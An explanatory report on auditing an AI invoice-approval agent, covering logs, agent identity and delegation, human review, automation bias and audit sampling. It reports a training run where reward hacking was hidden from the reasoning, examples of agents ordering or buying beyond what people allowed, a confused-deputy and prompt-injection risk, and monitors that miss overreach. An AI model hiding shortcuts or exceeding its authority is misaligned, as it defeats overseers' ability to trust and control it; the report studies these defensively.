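
Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example of how training can make a model's reasoning diverge from its behaviour. The example concerns reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts that earn a good score without properly doing the task. Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

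During the run, features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, while terms related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

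The percentages come from one small run that didn't involve invoices, so an auditor can infer little from them about any particular agent. But a company and its auditor usually don't know how the vendor trained the model, so reasoning that looks proper is weak evidence that the agent had proper reasons. The auditor can make more use of reasoning that looks improper. For example, if the agent wrote that it skipped the bank-details check because the queue was long, the auditor should look for other invoices where it did the same.

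The auditor can also test a stated reason. If the agent often writes that it approved an invoice because the bank details were unchanged, the auditor can change the details on copies of several invoices and run the agent on them in a test system. If the agent still approves them and gives the same reason, the written reasoning is not reliable evidence that the check took place.

### Retention, privacy and logging rules

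Even a good log is no use if the company deletes it before the audit. Suppose the harness keeps entries for 90 days and the auditor first asks for them on 15 November. Everything from before 17 August is gone, including all of version 1 and most of version 2. The auditor should report the deletion as a record-keeping failure, not as proof that the agent broke its mandate. The company should keep the entries at least until the audit is finished, or longer if accounting law requires it. Any independent record has to last as long as the log it supports.

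The logs may contain personal data, such as the names of suppliers' staff and the bank details of self-employed people. As Brömme notes, recording more makes events easier to reconstruct but can add privacy and deletion duties. Zhao would limit the independent record to the fields that the auditor's decision rule needs, with restricted access and a fixed retention period. The agent log can also hold an invoice's hash and location instead of its full text. If the company has to delete the invoice, the hash chain stays intact, but the auditor can no longer check the invoice's contents.

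Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. A July 2026 amendment postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. An invoice agent would normally fall outside both groups. Zhao points out that even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

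More detailed standards are being developed. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, reached the final-draft stage in August 2026. A European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, was still going through approval in late September. In the meantime, the company and its auditor would do well to agree on which fields to log before the year begins, because nobody can reliably add missing fields to existing entries.

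## Tracing a transaction to whoever decided it

Even with complete logs, an auditor who asks "who did this?" about a payment can get several correct answers. The question combines four others, and the auditor can answer only some of them from records.

Suppose a warehouse manager at the invented company writes to the ordering agent: "Get a price for repairing the loading bay floor, but don't order anything yet." The agent collects three quotes and orders the repair from one of the contractors for 4,600 euros. The contractor does the work and emails to say so. The ordering agent records the service as complete and forwards the invoice to the invoice agent, which approves it. Treasury pays, and the manager disputes the payment.

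| Question | Answer for the floor repair | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which software acted? | The ordering agent placed the order, and the invoice agent approved the invoice | Records, if each agent has its own identity |
| Under whose authority? | The manager asked only for a price, but the agent's mandate allows orders up to 5,000 euros | Records of who allowed what, and a company rule on whether a request can narrow the mandate |
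| Whose choice fixed the amount and the payee? | The contractor set the price, and the ordering agent chose the contractor | Records, in part. They show the quotes and the choice but not the reason for it |
| Who answers for it? | Possibly the manager, the head of purchasing, the company or the vendor | A company rule, a contract or the law |

The invoice agent only compared documents, and the treasury employee released a weekly batch, so neither chose the contractor or the price. If no person made that choice, the auditor should say so instead of naming whoever was nearest to the transaction. Zhao notes that an auditor can't establish who bears legal responsibility, even with every record.

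### How attribution fails

If the ordering agent signs in with the manager's account, the purchasing system records that the manager ordered the repair. *AI Identity* (2026) traces this problem to OAuth, a common protocol for giving a program limited access without sharing a password. OAuth's designers had human users in mind. Companies that apply it to agents unchanged tend either to let the agent reuse the person's access token (the digital pass a system accepts as permission) or to issue a permanent key with broad permissions.

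A shared service account shows that software acted, but not which software. Carleton (2026) writes in a draft internet specification that in practice companies don't give each agent its own credential, and that all the agents in an installation share one. If the ordering and invoice agents shared an account, the auditor couldn't tell from the account records whether one agent had both placed the order and approved the invoice.

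Attribution can also fail when each agent has its own account but one hands work to another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) explains that existing access software typically keeps only the most recent caller in a chain. The accounting system would then receive only the invoice agent's identity. Losing the earlier callers also makes it easier for a caller with little authority to get a program with more authority to misuse it, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. For example, the ordering agent can't approve an invoice, but it might get one approved by telling an agent with that power that the work is done.

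*AI Identity* reports that, as of April 2026, no production-ready standard existed for tracing a chain of agents back to a person in a way that every system along the chain could verify.

### Delegated authority, step by step

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on a draft called "AI Identity Management System". The draft appeared in September 2026 and replaced *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a July text by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) that applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones.

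The agent first needs its own identity. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier per agent and a cryptographic credential that proves the agent controls it. The credential should expire quickly, and the language model must never be able to access it, so that instructions hidden in a supplier's file can't make the model reveal it. The identifier is supposed to stay stable, so the invoice agent might keep the same one through all three versions, and the auditor would need the agent log to tell which version acted.

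When an agent acts for a person, its access token should identify both in separate fields, so that the purchasing system can record "ordering agent, for the warehouse manager". *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate delegation token that the person signs. This token refers to the identity tokens of the person and the agent, specifies when the permission expires, and can limit what the agent may do.

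An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf that names no person. Such a token is accurate for the 96,000 invoices, because no employee requested each approval. The agent's authority comes from the mandate that the head of accounts payable signed. Leaving the field for a person empty is better than entering a clerk's name to make the record look complete.

A token that names both parties may still permit far more than one payment, so when a person has to approve a payment, the grant should specify the exact payee and amount. Kasselman and colleagues warn that a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not authorization by itself. The agent should ask the authorization server to contact the person separately, for example through a notification on their phone. A clerk approving an invoice for 7,000 euros would see the supplier, bank account and amount in the notification, and the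 server would record a grant for that payment only.

The draft also describes transaction tokens, which a program obtains in exchange for a broader access token. A transaction token can fix the amount, and nobody can use it for another transaction or a different sum. It protects a payment from later changes but doesn't show that a person approved it.

The company would need grants for the 24,000 invoices that go to people, or about 96 per working day. Zhao would let one grant cover a defined batch, because asking for each approval separately may lead people to approve without thinking.

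Finally, the accounting system should compare each payment request with the grant and refuse it if the payee, bank account or amount differs. It should use fixed rules, because South and colleagues also consider plain-language permissions too unreliable to enforce limits alone. The auditor can test this in the same way as the agent's approval limit, with a request for 7,100 euros under a grant for 7,000. If the request goes through, the company can only find mismatches afterwards, by comparing grants with payments.

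### Authority in a chain of agents

An agent shouldn't be able to pass on more authority than it has. The proposal *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) requires this at every handover and requires systems to validate the whole delegation chain. Tallam defines an agent's authority as only the permissions that every link in the chain allows.

For the floor repair, the manager and the ordering agent may both request prices and place orders, up to 10,000 euros for the manager and 5,000 euros for the agent. The manager's request, treated as a grant, allows only price requests, so the intersection of the three is price requests alone. In tests of Tallam's policy software, this kind of narrowing worked in every trial and decisions took less than ten microseconds. The tests didn't include a full system with live agents.

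The same rule supports segregation of duties. The ordering agent can't give the invoice agent power to approve invoices, because it doesn't have that power itself. The approval has to rest on the separate mandate from the head of accounts payable. The ordering agent may therefore tell the invoice agent that an invoice has arrived, but its message shouldn't count as permission to pay.

South and colleagues suggest that the second agent restate its permissions in a structured form for either the user or the first agent to approve. An auditor looking for human authorization should count only the user's approval.

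Companies also need to be able to cancel one link without stopping everything. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent work, describes a method that keeps a shared agent accessible as long as another independent line of authorization remains valid. If the warehouse manager left, the company could cancel what that manager had delegated while the ordering agent kept working for other managers.

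### What the IETF draft leaves open

The draft doesn't specify how to turn a task into permissions. Kasselman and colleagues place this in a planning step before the agent asks for access, and they treat the method as out of scope. But the floor dispute depends on this step, because someone or something had to turn "don't order anything yet" into a permission that excluded orders. South and colleagues would have a language model draft the structured rule and the person review it, though they concede that people can miss subtle translation errors.

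The draft also leaves each company to decide what the policy contains and what counts as compliance. Asking a person for confirmation halfway through a task may need more design work, according to the draft. The minimum audit fields omit the payee and amount, so the company has to add them.

As a draft, it creates no legal duty. The auditor can use it to judge whether a design is sensible, but failing to follow it isn't a control deficiency by itself.

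### The disputed payment, with and without the records

Suppose that in the first version of the records, the ordering agent used the manager's account and the invoice agent used a shared one. The second version follows the steps above.

| Event | Without records of delegation | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A chat message, if the company kept it | A grant to request prices, which the manager confirmed |
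| Order for 4,600 euros | The manager's account | The ordering agent, for the manager, with no grant to order |
| Completion of the repair | The manager's account | The ordering agent, citing the contractor's email |
| Invoice approval | A shared service account | The invoice agent, under mandate version 1 |
| Payment | A treasury employee | A treasury employee, with a reference to the original request |

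Without the records, the manager appears to have ordered the repair and confirmed it was complete. The chat message may support the manager's story, but it doesn't show who placed the order. The auditor can't resolve the dispute from this evidence and should say so.

If the purchasing system had kept and checked the records, it should have refused the order, which would have prevented the dispute. If it kept the records but didn't check them, the auditor can still show that the order exceeded the manager's request, provided the grant log is complete. The invoice agent stayed within its mandate because the supplier, order, delivery record and amount all met its conditions. The failure occurred in purchasing, although accounts payable made the payment.

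The grant log might instead contain a later grant, in which the manager's account approved this contractor and 4,600 euros. That would be strong evidence against the manager, although it wouldn't show whether the manager read the request before approving it.

The shared reference in the last row makes the trace much faster. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) proposes a task reference that appears in the records of every company involved. The reference does not authorize anything itself, so it has to be tied to the signed record of what the person allowed.

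### Agent payment protocols

When an agent buys from an online shop, the seller and the payment firms also need evidence that someone authorized the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this evidence through signed digital records. AP2 calls these records mandates, but they cover particular purchases and are much narrower than the invoice agent's mandate.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which shows the payment firms what it may pay. A buyer who is present sees the finished basket and signs for it. A buyer who won't be present signs a set of conditions in advance, called an open mandate, and the agent later uses its own key to sign a closed mandate for a specific basket. The merchant and payment firms must check the basket and payment against the buyer's conditions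 with fixed code, not a language model.

Suppose an office manager signs an open mandate for 20 headsets at no more than 60 euros each. The agent buys 20 at 55 euros, but the plugs don't fit the company's phones. The records can prove that the office manager's key signed the conditions, that the agent accepted this basket and that the basket met the conditions, but not that the office manager wanted these headsets. The agent drafts the conditions from the office manager's request, and AP2 doesn't specify how. If the request mentioned the plug, but the agent left it out and the office manager signed without noticing, the signed conditions are evidence against the office manager's complaint.

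AP2 is more helpful when the agent had no permission to buy at all. In Luitel's example, a shopper asks an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service all have accurate records, but no record links the charge to the task. The retailer could have refused the order if it had required a valid checkout mandate, because the shopper never authorized a purchase.

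An auditor can also look for two completed purchases under one open mandate. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it can't approve several purchases on the same authority.

The protocol does not cover dispute resolution, record retention or delegation between shopping agents. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes card payments as the starting point and lists real-time bank transfers among later additions, so for now AP2 is more relevant to employees' card purchases than to the company's 120,000 supplier invoices. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, is continuing the work.

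US law may eventually require more records. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents authorized to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved.

### Who answers for the agent

AP2's documentation leaves open whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or a payment firm is accountable when a purchase goes wrong. The protocol provides evidence to help payment networks decide. For an agent inside a company, the main candidates for accountability are a named employee, the company and the vendor.

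Naming an owner, as COSO expects, means that someone has to explain errors and can stop the agent. But the head of accounts payable didn't see the 96,000 approvals and can't change the vendor's model, so blaming that person for every wrong approval would be unfair. It makes more sense to hold the owner responsible for the mandate, for testing and for how quickly the company responds to errors.

Outsiders will usually hold the company responsible. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The judge disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's digital infrastructure. The doctrine of apparent authority can also bind a company to an act that an outsider reasonably believed it had authorized, but how courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents is still uncertain.

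If the ordering agent had placed orders from a company address all year, the floor contractor could argue that this order looked as valid as the others. The company might then owe the 4,600 euros even though no employee had authorized the repair. The auditor would have a control failure to report, but the expense might still belong in the accounts.

One argument for holding the vendor responsible is that it may be the only party able to fix a fault in the model or harness. But the SEC's chief accountant has ruled out passing management's responsibility for financial reporting to a vendor. A contract can still let the company recover its losses from the vendor, and the company would then need records that distinguish faults in the vendor's software from the company's own bad instructions.

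Even when every agent has an owner, the connections between agents may not. In the invented company, purchasing owns the ordering agent and accounts payable owns the invoice agent, but nobody owns the message between them that reports a completed repair. The auditor should ask who approved that connection and who has the authority to switch it off.

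## Testing whether people review what they approve

Many companies rely on human approval to limit the risk from agents. In the invented company, two clerks share the 24,000 invoices that the agent passes on. For each invoice, the clerk sees the agent's summary and its recommendation to approve or reject. The auditor has to find out whether the clerks would notice a wrong recommendation.

### What the clerks should be able to catch

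BDO suggests asking what the reviewer can see, whether anyone can change the data, and whether the review is substantive or just a sign-off. Suppose a supplier bills 9,600 euros for an order of 6,900, and the agent misreads the invoice as 6,900. Because the amount is above 5,000 euros, the agent passes the invoice to a clerk, with a summary in which everything matches. A clerk who sees only the summary can't catch the error, so the screen has to show the supplier's original file, the order, the delivery record and the bank account used for the last payment.

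An approval request should also show what the approval will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files, and in 31 of them the approval request showed a command but not its effect. "Approve exception 4,417?" has the same fault, and "Pay 7,000 euros to an account this supplier has never used" is much better.

Help from AI isn't harmful in itself. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court papers with an assistant that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose by 6% and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement.

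The company should specify which errors the review must catch, and above what size. A wrong bank account matters at any amount. A difference of 500 euros may look too small to matter, but in 2% of the 24,000 invoices it would add up to 240,000 euros. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, adds that companies designed their traditional reviews to catch human errors, not the risks that AI brings. For example, a clerk used to typing errors may not expect a well-written explanation for a delivery that never happened.

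The review also has to leave a record. *AI for ICFR* (Elggren, Qiu and Norton, 2026) lists sign-off, reperformance and documented corroboration as evidence for this kind of review. To judge a sign-off, the auditor would want to know when the invoice appeared on the screen, which documents the clerk opened, what the agent recommended, and what the clerk decided or changed. The auditor would want these details whether or not the system also records the approval as a grant.

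### Whether two clerks have enough time

The auditor can estimate the time needed by watching an experienced clerk from another team check a few invoices of each kind.

| Why the agent passed it on | Invoices | What the clerk has to do | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5,000 euros, otherwise in order | 14,000 | Compare the original invoice with the order and delivery | 4 | 56,000 |
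| More than 2% off, or no match | 8,000 | Find the cause and ask the buyer or warehouse | 9 | 72,000 |
| New supplier or changed bank details | 2,000 | Also confirm the account by calling a known number | 15 | 30,000 |
| All | 24,000 | | 6.6 on average | 158,000 |

Each clerk works 220 days a year and 7.5 hours a day, and spends 60% of that time on these invoices and the rest on supplier queries and the monthly close. Together they have 118,800 minutes, or just under 5 minutes per invoice, but they need 6.6. That is about a quarter less time than they need, so they must be rushing some checks or skipping them. To keep up, they would have to spend 80% of their day on reviews. The auditor can report this as a design problem before testing any approvals.

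Averages also hide days when reviewers have less time for each invoice. If 240 invoices arrive while one of the two clerks is on holiday, the other has about 1.1 minutes for each. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a decision doesn't belong in an approval queue if the time allowed is shorter than a competent reviewer needs.

### How often people catch an AI system's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system didn't flag. A clerk makes the first kind of error by approving a wrong match because the agent recommended it, and the second by missing a duplicate the agent didn't mention.

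*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) probably reports the experiment closest to invoice checking. In it, 2,784 online workers each checked ten figures supposedly extracted by AI from emissions tables in company reports. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. An equivalent error in accounts payable might be a surcharge that the contract doesn't allow.

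Half the workers had to correct each figure they rejected, and they rejected fewer than the others. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Still, an auditor should compare how much work it takes to approve and to reject. If approving takes one click and rejecting means writing to the supplier, the system favours approval. Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for the most accurate workers made no consistent difference.

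Online workers have little at stake, so these figures may not apply to a finance department. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own field.

But experts can miss AI's errors too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an older test of 27 radiologists, in which 12 of 40 mammograms came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a wrong score, labelled as coming from a person or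 from AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they thought AI had given it.

There is less evidence from accounting itself. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, reports on a study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie that surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed data from 79 firms. Senior accountants tended to step in when the AI system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the system had flagged it as uncertain. Giving exceptions to the newest clerk may therefore be risky.

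The best usage data comes from coding. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt agents more often. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts because of fatigue and time pressure.

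Anthropic also ran an experiment that separates the two explanations. During a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers received one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval. Even so, the decline is a good reason to look separately at what clerks approve late in the day.

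In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models how long a sensible worker would check, given how often they believe the agent makes errors. An error takes κ minutes on average to find, R minutes to fix before payment and c minutes to undo afterwards. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate q is above κ/(c − R), and the best checking time is then κ × ln(q ÷ that threshold). In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so the threshold is about 0.85%.

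If 3% of the agent's recommendations are wrong and the clerk knows this, the clerk in the model spends 6.3 minutes checking each invoice, and about 200 of the 720 errors get through. A clerk who believes the rate is 0.5% wouldn't check at all, and all 720 would get through. The clerk might believe this because a manager quoted the agent's accuracy on the 96,000 easier invoices. The numbers depend on Lijo's assumptions about how people search, but in any version of the model, a clerk who trusts the agent too much checks less, even though the agent makes no fewer errors. Auditors should therefore ask clerks how often they think the agent is wrong.

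### Four tests of the clerks' work

Suppose the auditor obtains these results for the two clerks, who receive invoices at random.

| Measure | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from display to decision | 14 seconds | 4 minutes 10 seconds |
| Invoices for which the clerk opened the original file | 22% | 91% |
| Recommendations rejected or changed | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Planted errors caught, out of 30 | 7 | 24 |

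**Time.** Checking how long each approval took takes little work and covers every invoice. Fourteen seconds is not enough to open an invoice and compare it with an order and a delivery record, so Clerk A's approvals look doubtful. A long time is much weaker evidence, because the clerk may have been away from the desk. *AgentHop* (2026), which timed people checking research questions, excluded every review over 300 seconds as time away from the keyboard and found a median of 88 seconds for the rest. The same cutoff would exclude many of the difficult invoices, so the record of opened documents is a better guide to long approvals. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent 55 seconds on average whether they answered correctly or not.

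Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise with the complexity of what is being reviewed. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior just to satisfy the measure. For example, a clerk who knows that reviews must last at least two minutes can leave an invoice open for that long without reading it.

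A low rate of rejections and changes may mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer isn't checking its work, so the auditor needs a separate estimate of the agent's error rate. If 3% of recommendations are wrong, each clerk's 12,000 should have included about 360 wrong ones. Clerk A rejected or changed 48, and so missed at least 312. Clerk B rejected or changed 300, but some of those recommendations may have been right. The company can't use the clerks' approvals to estimate the agent's accuracy, because Clerk A's 99.6% acceptance rate measures how often Clerk A accepts recommendations rather than how often they are right.

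**Reperformance** means rechecking approved invoices from the source documents, without looking at the agent's summary. It gives the best evidence of whether the decisions were right, and it can cover the whole year. However, if the agent is wrong on 3% of invoices, it would be right on about 58 in a sample of 60, and a clerk who approved everything would look nearly perfect. The auditor learns most about the clerks from the invoices the agent got wrong, so it makes sense to search for those first, for example by comparing payments with supplier statements.

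With management's written consent, the auditor plants invoices with known errors in the clerks' queue. Thirty over six weeks would be less than 2% of what each clerk sees. The errors should include swapped digits, changed bank accounts, duplicates, and charges that the contract forbids, since using only obvious errors would overstate how well the clerks review. Treasury has to block payment of these invoices, and someone has to remove the entries before the accounts close. In some countries the company must also consult staff representatives.

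This is the most direct test of whether a clerk is paying attention, and Clerk A clearly fails it. But the test covers only those six weeks, so it is weak evidence about January. Clerks may also become more careful once they hear about the test, which is good for the company but makes the result less representative.

A company can collect some of this evidence as part of the process. For example, the clerk could record a decision on a random tenth of invoices before the system shows the agent's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues expect this to reduce the agent's influence on the clerk and give auditors a record to check. But it takes time that the two clerks don't have, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory verification can become a formality or make people stick to a mistaken first view.

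### Approving invoices one at a time or in batches

Suppose a cleaning contractor raises its prices by 4%, as the contract allows. The agent passes 240 invoices to a clerk because each is more than 2% above its order. Checking them separately would take 36 hours at 9 minutes each. The clerk could instead read the price clause, confirm the date and percentage, and approve a closed list of the 240 invoices, totalling 312,000 euros. A fixed rule would then check that each invoice is exactly 4% above its order and matches a delivery.

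A batch can also reveal problems that a single invoice can't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in that action. Two invoices for the same cleaning visit may each look fine to different clerks, but the duplication is easier to see when both are in one list.

There is some evidence that people engage more with larger decisions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those users probably just wanted a different plan, so the gap doesn't measure how well they catch errors.

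Rules set in advance are less promising. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who reviewed each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven. The rate was 20 percentage points lower among people who first set rules for types of action. They had chosen "ask me" for 81% of their rules, then approved most of the agent's requests. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11 but didn't reliably save time overall.

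Batch approval seems reasonable when the invoices share one reason for review, the list can't change after approval, and the fixed rule covers everything else. The auditor then has to test that rule as an automated control. Invoices from new suppliers or with changed bank details should stay out of batches. The main risk is that one mistake affects every item. If the clerk misread the contract and no increase was due, the company would overpay by 12,000 euros.

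### A second model as the reviewer

In Anthropic's experiment, a second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers had seen. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only 6 that it allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a person clicking through requests adds almost nothing to a good automated check.

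The model did somewhat worse on real cases. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In these misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. The developers withhold the agent's explanations from the model so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. Withholding them is worth copying in invoice checks. Anthropic also says that the model doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

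AI reviewers can also become lax. Lijo had one check AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none under the true rate. A more detailed review form does not necessarily help. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), two small models reviewed 288 cases each. Requiring them to copy out a key figure raised one model's exactly correct answers from 24 to 34 but lowered the other's from 23 to 17.

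As a compromise, the second model could screen everything and pass the doubtful items to people. This works only if people take the warnings seriously. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model referred all seven out-of-task actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them anyway. The requests didn't include a reason for the referral, so adding a clear one might help.

The invented company would do better to use a second model to compare the original documents and flag the invoices that need the most time from the clerks. The model can't approve any of the 24,000 invoices itself unless the head of accounts payable amends the mandate. Whether the model flags invoices or approves them, the auditor would test it with planted errors, just like the clerks.

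## Deciding how many transactions to test

Nobody reviewed the 96,000 invoices that the agent approved alone, so the auditor has to test some of those approvals directly. Auditors usually test a fixed automated control on one item of each kind. For a control that people carry out many times a day, audit firms commonly test 25 to 60 items, but an agent isn't exactly like either kind of control.

### Why one item can be enough

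The consultancy Protiviti (2022) describes how to test the match between invoice, order and delivery in SAP, a widely used accounting system. The tester reviews the tolerance settings, then runs one case that should pass and one that should exceed the tolerance. If the invented company's accounting system enforced the 2% rule, two test invoices would be enough, one 1.9% above its order and the other 2.1% above.

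Two cases are enough because a program with fixed rules treats every invoice the same way. The British version of ISA 330, which the FRC updated in September 2025, lets auditors expect an automated control to work consistently unless someone changes the program or the tables and files it uses.

The PCAOB lets auditors rely on a control's test result in later years, a practice it calls benchmarking. They have to verify that the control hasn't changed since the last test and keep testing the general IT controls. Benchmarking works best when the control corresponds to a defined program, the software is stable, and a reliable report shows when each program was compiled.

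The invoice agent does badly on all three. No defined program contains its judgment that "hard hats" are safety helmets, the company changed the agent twice in a year, and the company's records may not include the date of a vendor's model update. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software whose code the customer can't modify. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent if the vendor keeps updating the model.

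Auditors need a larger sample when clerks do the work, because clerks get tired, go on holiday and misunderstand instructions, so one correct approval is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Like a clerk, an agent makes judgments and gives variable results. It doesn't get tired, but it may repeat the same mistake on every similar invoice. KPMG places such tools on a spectrum from fixed-rule automation to probabilistic AI and uses a tool's position to help identify its risks.

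A company can reduce the variation by configuring the model to always choose its most likely output. This helps when the agent processes the same invoice twice, but new invoices are rarely identical to old ones. The auditor should therefore test a sample of the model's decisions, and use the two-case test only for limits that the accounting system enforces.

### What the sampling standards require

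Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, which has applied since 1983, the auditor considers three things when choosing a sample size: the highest deviation rate at which they would still rely on the control (the tolerable rate), the rate they expect to find, and the risk they accept of trusting a control that is worse than the sample suggests.

The PCAOB suggests a tolerable deviation rate of 5% or less if the auditor relies heavily on the control and does no other tests of it, and 10% or more if the auditor relies on it less or has other evidence. It mentions an accepted risk of 5% to 10%, or 95% to 90% confidence.

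The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international standard, allows auditors to set the sample size by formula or by professional judgment. Either way, they have to define clearly what counts as a deviation and obtain evidence that the list they sample from is complete. For the invoice agent, an approval should count as a deviation if it fails any condition of the mandate, because the conditions protect the company only when all of them are met.

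Both standards also cover items the auditor can't test, for example because the company deleted the log. If no alternative procedure works, the item ordinarily counts as a deviation.

Neither standard mentions AI agents, and guidance on agents contains few numbers. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend broader sampling, continuous monitoring and defined thresholds for acceptable variation, because agents can behave differently when their inputs or context change. Deloitte also prefers continuous monitoring to tests at a single point in time, and wants management and auditors to agree early on which evidence will be sufficient. In October 2025 the AICPA published questions and answers on analyzing whole populations and subpopulations, but RSM's *AICPA issues TQAs on use of technology* (2025) describes them as nonauthoritative guidance on auditors' own use of technology.

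Continuous monitoring is a good practice for the company, but the auditor still has to decide how much to test, because the monitoring is itself a control that needs testing.

### Calculating the sample size

Suppose a fraction *p* of the agent's approvals are deviations. One approval picked at random is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* approvals are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants this probability to be small when *p* equals the tolerable rate, because a clean sample would then be unlikely if the control were that bad. For 95% confidence, it must be no more than 5%. Solving for *n* gives:

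n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable rate)

The auditor rounds the result up. The formula applies only if the auditor expects no deviations and finds none.

| Confidence | Tolerable rate | Clean items needed | Deviations in 96,000 approvals at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 22 | 9,600 |
| 95% | 5% | 59 | 4,800 |
| 95% | 1% | 299 | 960 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 96 |

The accounting firm Patron Accounting reproduces tables from the AICPA's sampling guide that give the same sample sizes of 59 and 22. In the PCAOB's example, a sample of 60 items with no deviations can support a tolerable rate of 5%. A sample of 25 items, at the lower end of common practice, gives 90% confidence that the deviation rate is below about 9% if the auditor finds no deviations.

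The formula doesn't include population size, which has almost no effect unless the population is very small. A sample of 59 items therefore supports the same conclusion about 96,000 approvals as about 960,000. But a 5% error rate would mean 4,800 bad approvals in the smaller population and 48,000 in the larger one.

If the auditor finds one deviation in 60 items, the true deviation rate could be as high as about 7.7% at 95% confidence. To allow for one deviation and still support a rate of no more than 5%, the auditor has to test 93 items.

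Testing for a much lower tolerable rate takes far more time. If checking an approval against the original documents takes ten minutes, checking 59 takes about ten hours and checking 2,995 takes about 500. Few auditors could therefore find the time to verify by hand a company's promise that no more than one approval in a thousand is wrong.

### What 60 clean items can miss

Suppose 20 of the 96,000 approvals breach the mandate. The chance that a random sample of 60 contains at least one of them is:

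1 − (1 − 20/96,000)⁶⁰ ≈ 1.2%

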